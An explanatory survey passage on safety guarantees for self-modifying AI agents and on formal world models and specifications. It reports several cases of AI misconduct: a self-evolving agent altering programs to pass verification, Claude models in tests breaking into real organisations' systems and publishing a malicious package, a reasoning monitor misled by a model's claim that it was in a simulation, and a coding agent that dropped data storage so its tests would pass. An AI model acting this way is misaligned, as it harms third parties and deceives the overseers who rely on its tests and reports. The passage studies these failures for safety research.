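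An agent's score also doesn't show how good its successors will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found this mismatch and built a system that judges an agent by its descendants. If agent A solves 40 per cent of tasks and its descendants average 35 per cent, while agent B solves 30 per cent and its descendants average 45 per cent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a plausible success rate at random for each family of agents and extends the family with the highest draw, which gives families with few results a chance of being extended.

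The Huxley-Gödel Machine did better than earlier systems on both benchmarks and used less computing time. One of its agents, developed with GPT-5 mini and then run with GPT-5, matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of their measure is enough to simulate the Gödel machine. The real system can only estimate that value from a limited number of tests, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular change is an improvement.

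### Proving the program before training the model

In *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the planner writes and rewrites agents, which are programs that call other models. The user supplies a score to maximise and a rule that the program must obey on every input. SEVerA proves that each program obeys the rule before it trains the models inside. This is possible because every model call has three things around it:

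- A contract states what the output must satisfy. It can't contain "for every" or "there exists", so ordinary code can check it on any particular output.
- A rejection sampler runs the model up to five times and returns the first output that meets the contract. After each failure, the next prompt includes the conditions that failed.
- A fallback, which is ordinary code without a model, supplies the output if all five attempts fail. A verifier has proved that the fallback always meets the contract.

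In the refund example, a model call might choose the amount x under the contract 0 ≤ x ≤ paid − refunded. Suppose the customer has paid 80 dollars and already been refunded 50. If the model outputs 40, the check fails because only 30 dollars remain. If it then outputs 25, the sampler returns 25. After five failures, the fallback returns 0.

The returned value has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it is between 0 and 30. This argument doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it holds for every setting of them, including any that later fine-tuning might produce.

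The planner writes the rest of the program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which uses only the contracts. One of the paper's examples is a search for a formula that fits some noisy data. The user knows that the right formula gives at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x. The planner first proposed ax + b, with small neural networks choosing a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected this, since a and b could both be 0. The planner then proposed

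**f(x) = a·xᵈ, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8**

Every permitted choice of a and d satisfies the user's conditions, so training only had to fit the data. It produced 1.11·x^0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

### What the contracts prevented

Banerjee and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to test SEVerA on τ²-bench, the customer-service tasks also used for LeanGuard. The violation rate is the percentage of conversations that broke the company's formal rules.

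| Agent | Retail tasks completed | Retail violations | Airline tasks completed | Airline violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Self-evolving agent without constraints | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| Agent-C, a hand-written agent with rule checks | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

The rates of 76.3 and 68.4 per cent are for the bare model. Self-evolution removed most of the violations even without constraints, because the search favoured agents that completed their tasks. The constraints removed the rest, as expected from a design in which a checker examines every tool call. It is less clear that the constraints also made the agents more useful. The percentages fit test sets of 97 retail and 38 airline tasks, which would make SEVerA's lead over the unconstrained agent four retail tasks and three airline tasks.

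The clearest evidence of cheating comes from a different test, in which the agent must add notes, such as loop invariants, to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove it correct. An agent can make the proof easier by changing the program itself, for instance by giving a variable a different starting value. The self-evolving agent without constraints seemed to succeed on 88.9 per cent of one set of programs, but it verified only 84.8 per cent without changing the original code. SEVerA's contract requires the program to stay the same apart from the added notes, and its fallback returns the program untouched. SEVerA succeeded on 97.0 per cent and altered no programs, compared with 86.9 per cent for the best earlier agent. Much of the gain came from telling the model which condition it had failed. Without that feedback, SEVerA succeeded on 88.8 per cent.

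Although the theorem covers all later fine-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned a language model in only one experiment, on school mathematics problems. The contract in that experiment required each answer to be a grammatical expression. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 53.2 to 66.0 per cent and every answer remained grammatical, so about a third of the answers after fine-tuning met the contract but were wrong. The guarantee assumes that the user's checking functions satisfy their contracts and that Dafny correctly translates the finished program into Python.

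### An error budget for a lifetime of changes

The claim that an agent completes more tasks than before is about an average, so it can't be written as a contract on single outputs. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use a statistical certificate instead. Their gate compares a candidate with the current agent on fresh test cases, and accepts the candidate only if one that was no better would be unlikely to do so well.

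An ordinary test with a 5 per cent error rate isn't enough for an agent that keeps proposing changes. If 40 useless candidates each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. Wu and colleagues therefore set a single error budget for all attempts together. With a budget of 0.05, attempt number k may have an error probability of

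**0.05 / (k(k + 1))**

| Attempt | Permitted error probability | Budget used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 3 | 0.05/12 = 0.0042 | 0.0375 |

After n attempts the total is 0.05 × n/(n + 1), which never reaches 0.05. The theorem follows from the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so however long the agent runs, the probability that it ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5 per cent.

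The attempts don't have to be independent, which matters because each accepted change influences what the agent proposes next. But each test has to be valid given everything that came before it, so the gate must fix the candidate before it draws the test cases. Rejected attempts also use up their share of the budget.

The certificate covers only one average score, so a change can pass even if it makes some cases worse. The theorem doesn't limit rare disasters or guarantee any progress.

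### How much the budget helps

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small program that estimates areas under curves, where they could calculate the true effect of every change. They ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds under each rule:

| Rule for accepting a change | Trajectories that accepted a non-improving change | Final success rate | Paired tests per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight sampled cases | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
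| Screening, then a 5 per cent test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within the lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The full method prevented every error that screening made, but used about nine times as many tests. The ordinary 5 per cent test also made no errors, so the improvement came from confirming each change on fresh data, not from the shared budget. When the program's tolerance was cut to a tenth, even screening alone made no errors.

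In a second simulation, with artificial gains and losses, the budget did reduce the proportion of trajectories with a false acceptance, from 3–4 per cent to 0.2 per cent or less. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. The budget also blocked useful changes, and the agents ended with lower scores.

The budget makes later improvements harder to confirm. At the tenth attempt, the permitted error probability is 0.00045. In the second simulation, the test confirmed the same modest gain 24 per cent of the time on the first attempt and less than 5 per cent of the time on the tenth. No test limited to the same 512 observations could have confirmed it more than 15 per cent of the time on the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed limit, the agent will accept only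 finitely many changes.

More test cases help, but confirming small gains requires a lot of them. By one of their formulas, a 90 per cent chance of confirming a 10-point gain on the first attempt requires about 2,400 paired cases, and a 1-point gain requires 100 times as many. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its most promising SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks.

Wu and colleagues also ran two attempts with a real image classifier. In 3,941 of 25,000 paired draws, the first candidate was right and the current network was wrong. The reverse happened in 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had looked slightly better during development, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it.

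### Gains on failed tasks, losses on old ones

Many self-modifying agents propose changes after studying their failures, and a change that fixes a failure can break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when such a change is still worth adopting. A harness is everything in an agent except the language model, including its prompts, code and tools. Their condition is

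**gain from failed tasks > (1 − failure rate) × δ**

where the gain is a fraction of all tasks, and δ is the most that success rates on previously solved tasks may change on average.

Suppose an agent fails 30 of 100 tasks. A new harness solves 10 of those, and success rates on the other 70 change by at most 0.1 on average. In the worst case, the new harness loses 7 tasks, so its net gain is at least 3. If success rates could change by 0.2, it could lose 14 tasks and the condition would fail. Cai and colleagues' gate estimates the gain and the possible loss from test tasks and allows for sampling error. Over a series of updates, the guaranteed gains add up with high probability.

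This gate stops working for very good agents. If an agent already solves 92 tasks out of 100, a successor can gain at most 8 but could lose 9.2 through a change of 0.1 on the other 92, so the gate would reject even a perfect successor. A second rule avoids this by measuring the candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted loss. This rule still needs more tests as the agent approaches perfection, because the remaining gains get smaller.

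The gate was very cautious. Cai and colleagues generated 288 modifications to an agent that solves data-science programming problems. Between 26 and 39 per cent, depending on the generation method, appeared to meet the target on separate tasks, but the gate approved only two modifications. Repeated runs confirmed that one rejected modification did improve performance on those tasks. The gate had estimated its gain at 0.146, almost three times the required 0.05, but with 48 test tasks the lower bound on the gain was only 0.038.

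Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a correctly approved first update improves the agent but leaves it unable to generate any further change that qualifies. A certificate for the agent's current score can't detect this sort of problem, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure is meant to.

### What the agent must not be able to change

Wu and colleagues' theorem depends on a verification layer that no candidate can rewrite or bypass. This layer contains the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the code that runs the test, and the record of how much of the error budget the agent has used.

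An agent that could reset the attempt counter would get a new allowance of 0.025 each time. After 40 resets the allowances would add up to 1, and a bound of 100 per cent guarantees nothing. This could happen unintentionally if the counter went back to 1 whenever the software restarted. An agent that could read the confirmation cases in advance could prepare answers to them.

Replacing the evaluator needs its own justification, because a certificate under the old evaluator doesn't show that the new one is sound. Replacing a proof checker raises the same difficulty, as Löb's theorem showed. The other systems also keep something fixed. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how the outer program scores them, and SEVerA's planner can't change the user's rule or the functions that check it.

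According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Wu and colleagues' theorem permits this because it allows candidates to come from anywhere, but only if the system cannot modify the evaluator or the error accounts. Cai and colleagues describe a more conventional safeguard in MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of agents in production. MOSS asks the user to approve each update and restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

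### Updates that look identical to the test

A secure evaluator can still miss important differences between updates. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simple grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four possible updates to the agent's program all reach the goal in five steps and earn a reward of 50, but two of them displace the sushi. The existing check uses only the reward and the number of steps, so it cannot distinguish between the four updates.

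Adjusting the pass mark can't help, because any rule that depends only on those two numbers gives the same answer for all four updates. More test runs wouldn't help either, because Wu and colleagues' gate could correctly certify that all four updates score better than the old agent, including the two that displace the sushi.

DoppelVet adds a comparison before the agent stores an update:

1. It searches for an alternative update with exactly the same results on the existing check but visibly different behaviour.
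2. It runs both updates from the same starting state.
3. A language model judges whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It does this twice, with the two shown in opposite orders, and DoppelVet averages the scores.
4. DoppelVet accepts the update, rejects it, or abstains. If it abstains, the agent stays as it was.

Duan and colleagues followed 464 programs through ten generations of updates in grid worlds. Under the original rule, 141 programs (30.39 per cent) became less safe at some point. With DoppelVet, two did (0.43 per cent), and neither was still degraded at the end. With the best competing method, which uses four language-model critics but doesn't show them an alternative, 6.68 per cent did. DoppelVet also kept about 90 per cent of the safe updates it had a chance to keep.

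Grid worlds suit this method because they are small enough for a computer to try every candidate program. The improvement was much smaller when the updates were written notes for customer-service agents. The notes DoppelVet chose led to policy violations in 34 of 176 new conversations (19.3 per cent), compared with 40 (22.7 per cent) with the original check. In the 24 cases where one note led to a violation and the other didn't, DoppelVet chose the safer note 16 times, a result that random choice would match or beat about one time in 13.

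The benefit also depends on the judge. Duan and colleagues measured how often a judge rates a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. In the grid worlds, comparison raised this from 49 to 93 per cent for GPT-4.1, but Claude Opus 5 scored more than 99 per cent without it. For the customer-service notes, comparison raised Claude Opus 5's score from 90 to 94 per cent.

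Duan and colleagues point out that when DoppelVet prefers one update to another, this doesn't guarantee that either is safe. If both notes led the agent to break the rules, the judge could still prefer one of them.

### One update under three kinds of check

These methods are easiest to compare on the same update. For example, the refund agent might try to store the note "Skip the identity check if the customer knows the order number." This would let it finish more requests, but some of those requests would come from thieves.

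| Method | What approval means | What could happen to the note |
|---|---|---|
| SEVerA | Every output meets the written contract, for every input and every setting of the model | If the contract requires an identity check before each refund, the note can't cause a refund without one. Otherwise the contract doesn't restrict it |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | With at least 95 per cent probability, every change ever accepted raises the average score | If the score counts finished requests, the gate could certify the note as an improvement |
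| DoppelVet | A judge considered the update no riskier than an alternative with the same test results | The judge could reject the note after seeing one that keeps the identity check and finishes as many requests |

The proof is the strongest of these guarantees, but somebody must think of the identity check beforehand. DoppelVet's judge might detect the problem even if nobody had written a rule about it.

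The methods also differ in how reliable they remain over many updates. SEVerA's proof is as strong after a thousand rounds of fine-tuning as after one. The statistical bound also continues to hold, but each new attempt needs stronger evidence than the one before. A detection rate does not limit the total number of errors. If a judge misses 1 per cent of harmful updates and the agent proposes 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent, assuming the misses are independent. The chance could be higher if the agent learns from each rejection what the judge overlooks.

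## World models and specifications: the dispute and the evidence from deployed systems

Proofs about agents have so far mostly concerned things that software records, such as a running total or the label on a file. Much of the harm people worry about happens outside the software, in a patient's body, on a road or in somebody's mind. Proving anything about those outcomes requires a formal description of how the world responds to the agent and which outcomes are acceptable. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a description good enough to make the proof useful.

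### The case for guaranteed safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the best way to control an AI more intelligent than its makers, because even such an AI can't do what is provably impossible. They wanted to require proofs at every stage of a possible attack. For example, a group that planned to release an engineered virus would need an AI to design it, chips to run the AI and a machine to make the DNA, and under their proposal each would work only with a proof of safety.

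Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general approach and argue that testing isn't enough. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A driverless car that completes a million miles without a failure is probably quite safe, but only while traffic stays the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Even if traffic doesn't change, the test is only modest evidence of safety, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing.

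They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports using explicit models, but it isn't an example of proof, because engineers estimate the loads on a bridge and then add a safety margin.

The approach has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier tries to establish a statement of this form:

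**In every course of events that the world model allows, the system meets the specification, except with probability at most p.**

For a formal proof, p is 0. The AI itself can remain a black box, like the network inside the refund agent. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

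| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the training data carry the assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, compared with models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
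| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of basic physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Search that also uses the system's internal states |
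| 6 | | Hand-written rules for safety as a whole | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, combined with a search of internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

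The three scales are separate, so level 3 on one isn't comparable to level 3 on another. The refund theorem has an audited world model and a hand-written rule, which puts it at about level 3 on the first two scales, and its proof is short enough for level 10 on the third. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. If the world model is an opaque simulator, even a flawless proof establishes only what happens in the simulator.

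### When the world model may be wrong

A world model doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong at any one step is at most ε. Then, as Dalrymple and colleagues calculate, the real system should meet the specification with a probability of at least

**(1 − ε)ⁿ**

If a world model is wrong once in 1,000 steps on average, the chance that it makes no errors in 1,000 steps is only 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. An agent that works all day will soon need a more accurate model than anyone has.

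The value of ε also has to come from observation, so the formal guarantee depends on a statistical claim. A planner that looks for the best outcome according to the model will tend to pick plans that the model overrates, so a value of ε measured with one policy may be too low for another.

The other way to handle uncertainty is to describe a set of possible behaviours and prove that the specification holds for each one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for modelling people, since a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both accurate and understandable. It also works well for simpler systems. Suppose a controller has to keep a room between 18 and 24 degrees. The exact rates of warming and cooling are unknown, but measurements show that in one minute the room warms by 0.1 to 0.3 degrees with the heater on, and cools by 0.1 to 0.4 degrees with it off. The thermometer may be wrong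 by up to 0.5 degrees. Once a minute, the controller turns the heater on if the reading is below 21, and off otherwise.

If the heater is on, the true temperature is below 21.5, so a minute later it is below 21.8. It has also risen, so it can't have dropped below 18. If the heater is off, the true temperature is at least 20.5, so a minute later it is at least 20.1, and it can't have gone above 24 because it has fallen. By induction, a room that starts in the range stays there.

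The proof doesn't need a weather forecast or an exact starting temperature. If somebody opens a window in January, the room may cool even with the heater on, which the model doesn't allow. The theorem no longer applies, but a monitor could detect this within a few minutes and raise an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that software can check against events this way while the system runs.

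### Physics, missing data and the real machine

Sceptics object that existing proofs about machines cover only the electronics and software. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check part of its landing system's design for errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Developers of driverless cars verify some components but don't prove that the cars will never crash.

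The gap is wider in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI that can verify, for any genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below some bound. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, a computer might have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterium with a greatly reduced set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complicated than that bacterium.

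One reply is to choose a narrower specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a DNA machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time. The DNA machine needs no model of the body to compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences. But a new virus wouldn't be on the list, and a buyer could order fragments of a forbidden sequence from several suppliers so that each order passes the check. Proving the narrower property would still be useful, but it wouldn't establish a limit on harm.

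Dalrymple and colleagues reply more boldly that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because the AI needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes on the way, whereas a verifier has to cover every course of events that the AI's actions might start. Their more convincing argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them where people can inspect them. That is a good reason to write down a world model even if it is too rough to support a guarantee.

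A complete theory of physics wouldn't be enough either, because predictions also need a starting state, which can be hard to measure fully. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes when it was published in 2024. The verifier could again try to prove the specification for every starting state consistent with the measurements. That was easy for the room, where the starting temperature only had to be between 18 and 24 degrees. For a new drug, the measurements may be consistent with both a patient who tolerates the dose and one who dies from it. The verifier would then have to reject the drug or accept a probability instead of a proof.

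Even if all this has been done and a laboratory buys a DNA machine that comes with a proof, it still needs a way to check that the machine matches the one described in the proof. The machine could have a faulty transistor or a hidden back door. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because the user sees only text that arrives over the internet. Attackers have already compromised formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

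Tegmark and Omohundro would build everything from simple parts, such as sensors and memory chips, each with a proof based on physics. Tampering with a part would erase its secret keys, so the part could no longer identify itself as genuine. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, still lists as open the problem of giving someone who didn't produce a proof good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Existing methods from cryptography and supply-chain security need more work before they can do this.

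AI systems now write millions of lines of proofs, although sceptics also expected AI to be of little help until it was advanced enough to be dangerous anyway. Their objection may still hold for world models, because the recent gains have mostly been in mathematics and code, where a checker can reject mistakes. Compiling a model of human metabolism doesn't show whether the model is correct.

### What a camera sees

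Better physics wouldn't remove every difficulty in verifying driverless cars. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that some perception tasks may be impossible to specify formally. For example, a network may have to recognise pedestrians, but nobody has a formula over pixels that is true of exactly the images that contain one. The environment is also uncertain, and even the number of other road users may be unknown.

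Seshia and colleagues propose writing the specification for the whole car, and Dalrymple and colleagues adopt this approach. The requirement "the car never hits a stationary obstacle" can be stated in terms of positions rather than pixels. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The proof can then divide the requirement between the brakes, which have to achieve that deceleration, and the detector, which has to report every obstacle before the car is within 40 metres of it.

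The detector now has a precise requirement, but nobody can prove from the network's numbers that the detector meets it, because the requirement is about real obstacles and the network receives only images. Somebody has to measure how often the detector fails. Suppose it gets ten images of an obstacle between 60 and 40 metres away, and misses the obstacle in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, it would miss all ten only once in 10 billion cases. But a detector that doesn't recognise an overturned lorry in the first image probably won't recognise it in the next nine. If one obstacle in 10,000 is of this kind, the true failure rate is about a million times the calculated one.

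Dalrymple and colleagues state explicitly that redundant sensors must fail independently for their failure rates to be multiplied. The proof about the whole car is still useful, because it replaces a vague question about crashes with one that people can answer by measuring a single detector.

### Harm, deception and consent

Formal definitions of harm exist, but they are hard to apply. Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This requires a world model that can also predict that alternative course of events.

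Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on all kinds of facts about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then a verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, even when they know the facts.

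Consent is hard to specify for a more basic reason, which is that a specification can treat two traces differently only if their states or actions differ. Suppose two customers of the shop click "I agree" to a more expensive delivery after the same conversation. One understood the price, and the other took an ambiguous sentence to mean that delivery was free. The database records "approved = yes" for both, so any rule about the database and the messages treats them the same. A specification could distinguish them only if the state included what each customer believed, and the world model would then have to describe how sentences change beliefs. Specifying deception requires this too, and may also require a formal account of what the agent believes.

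Modelling customers with a set of possible behaviours is not enough to prove that the system follows a rule against manipulation. If the world model allows customers to react to a message in any way, even "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" might mislead someone, and the verifier has to reject every message. If the model allows only some reactions, somebody needs evidence that people never react in other ways. The refund theorem could let customers behave as they liked because its rule was about money, whereas a rule against manipulation is about the customers' own reactions.

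| | Keep the room between 18 and 24 degrees | Never manipulate the user |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must include | The temperature | What the user believes and wants, and would otherwise have decided |
| How to measure it | A thermometer with a known error | Questions to the user, whose answers the agent may have influenced |
| How it changes | Within limits that people have measured | Differently for each person and each wording |
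| What counts as a violation | 17.9 degrees | People disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation |
| How to tell that the model is wrong | A change outside the predicted limits | Often there is no visible sign |

Parts of the open task can be made bounded. For example, the shop could let its agent mention a deadline only if it is in the database. A guard can check this, which would stop the agent from inventing a sale that ends tonight, but not from choosing true facts that give a false impression. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure tends to stop being good once somebody optimises for it. An agent trained to sell more would have a reason to find misleading wording that the rule doesn't cover.

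Instead of writing the specification themselves, researchers have tried to infer it from what people choose or say, in the form of a reward function that assigns a score to each outcome. Usually many different reward functions fit the data, even when the data is unlimited, and the learned function is a network that nobody can read. In a related proposal, the agent and a person share a reward function that only the person knows, so the agent has to ask and learn. A proof that such an agent benefits the person would depend on a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, so the difficulty of specifying what people want would move into the world model.

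Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. They hope AI will make such a statement easier to write, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict and asking people to choose. That would help with the delivery example, though someone would still have to decide what the agent owed the customer who misunderstood.

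### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme published its first plan in early 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the country were to work on such guarantees.

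In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on specialised AI that could use the programme's tools, and put the money into tools for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

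ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director and was also one of the 17 researchers, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter.

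By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They aim to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, with subjects ranging from containing AI agents to code on Android phones. A further call, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for security products that must undergo both verification by AI and attacks by a separate team.

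The results ARIA describes from the earlier plan are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with companies on trials. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Some of those projects have closed and others continue. The programme ends in late 2027.

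ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not a failed attempt to model a power grid. Sceptics could still count it as a victory, since ARIA has moved from physical systems, where world models are hard to write, to software, where they are easier. The cancelled round would have tried guarantees on physical systems, which might have helped settle the dispute.

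### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment that added a fourth incident, from January.

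The reasoning that these tests were safe had the same structure as the refund theorem, although nobody had written it as a formal proof. The argument was that the test machines couldn't reach the outside world, so no model running on them could affect it. This argument is valid, but its premise about the environment was false, and checking the logic could not have revealed that.

A formal check on the network could have caught the mistake. A solver could search the network's configuration for a route from any test machine to a public address, just as permission provers search for forbidden requests. It would need the settings actually in force, including those on the partner's machines, because a proof based on the design documents would have repeated the mistake. Trying to open a public website from a test machine would have been cruder but would also have worked in this case, since one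 successful connection disproves isolation.

At first, Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed them to be simulated, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The September assessment withdraws this. It concludes that the models were biased in how they interpreted the evidence and reckless in pursuit of the task:

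- Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository, repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When the researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
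- An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In most reruns it carried on.

A correct belief about the environment would therefore not have been enough. The models also had no instructions about which systems they were allowed to attack, so a specification was missing too. A guard outside the model could have enforced one by letting the model contact only the machines listed for the exercise. This rule doesn't depend on what the model believes, and would have worked even with the internet connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which such a rule matters more. The testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a check for isolation would have been irrelevant.

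Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably. A newer type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A check that takes its world model from the agent can fail when that world model is wrong.

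The first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. After the search missed the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts offered no comparable opportunity. When the researchers recreated the conditions of one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

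The models in the tests were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, so none of these figures is a failure rate for Claude in ordinary use. Their behaviour in the simulated version also may not predict what they would do on the real internet. The incidents do show that the premise that these machines are isolated can be false for months without anyone noticing.

### A faster database that stored nothing

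Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The new version passed every test but was useless. The environment was as expected, but the tests didn't check that the database stored data, which is its main purpose.

The missing requirement is that once the database has confirmed that it saved a value, a later read returns that value, or a newer one that has replaced it, even if the computer has crashed and restarted in between. Without the crash condition, a database that keeps everything in working memory would meet the requirement, even though it would lose its data when the power went off. The world model therefore has to include crashes as steps that can happen at any moment. A proof attempt on the agent's version would then fail at the first crash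 after a save.

Even if the developers hadn't thought of this requirement, they could have asked for a proof that the new version does nothing the old version couldn't have done. This would protect every property of the old database that the model describes, including ones nobody had listed. It would also protect the old version's bugs, and it wouldn't help if the model left out crashes.

Lorica contrasts the case with lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean. Its central theorem is that if you compress any data and then decompress the result, you get back exactly what you started with:

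**decompress(compress(data)) = data**

AI agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, and had to restore the proof before each change could be accepted. In one benchmark the program compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust, though it used more memory and some other libraries were faster still. An agent could not have proved the theorem for a program that saved time by discarding data, but it could have done so for one that skipped compression altogether, since unchanged data is easy to recover. That flaw would show up only if someone measured the compressed files.

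The database example is a single case, reported without a count of how many other programs agents have optimised or how many of those lost something important. People are more likely to write about an agent that discards all the data than one that drops a rarely used feature, and they can't write about losses nobody has noticed.
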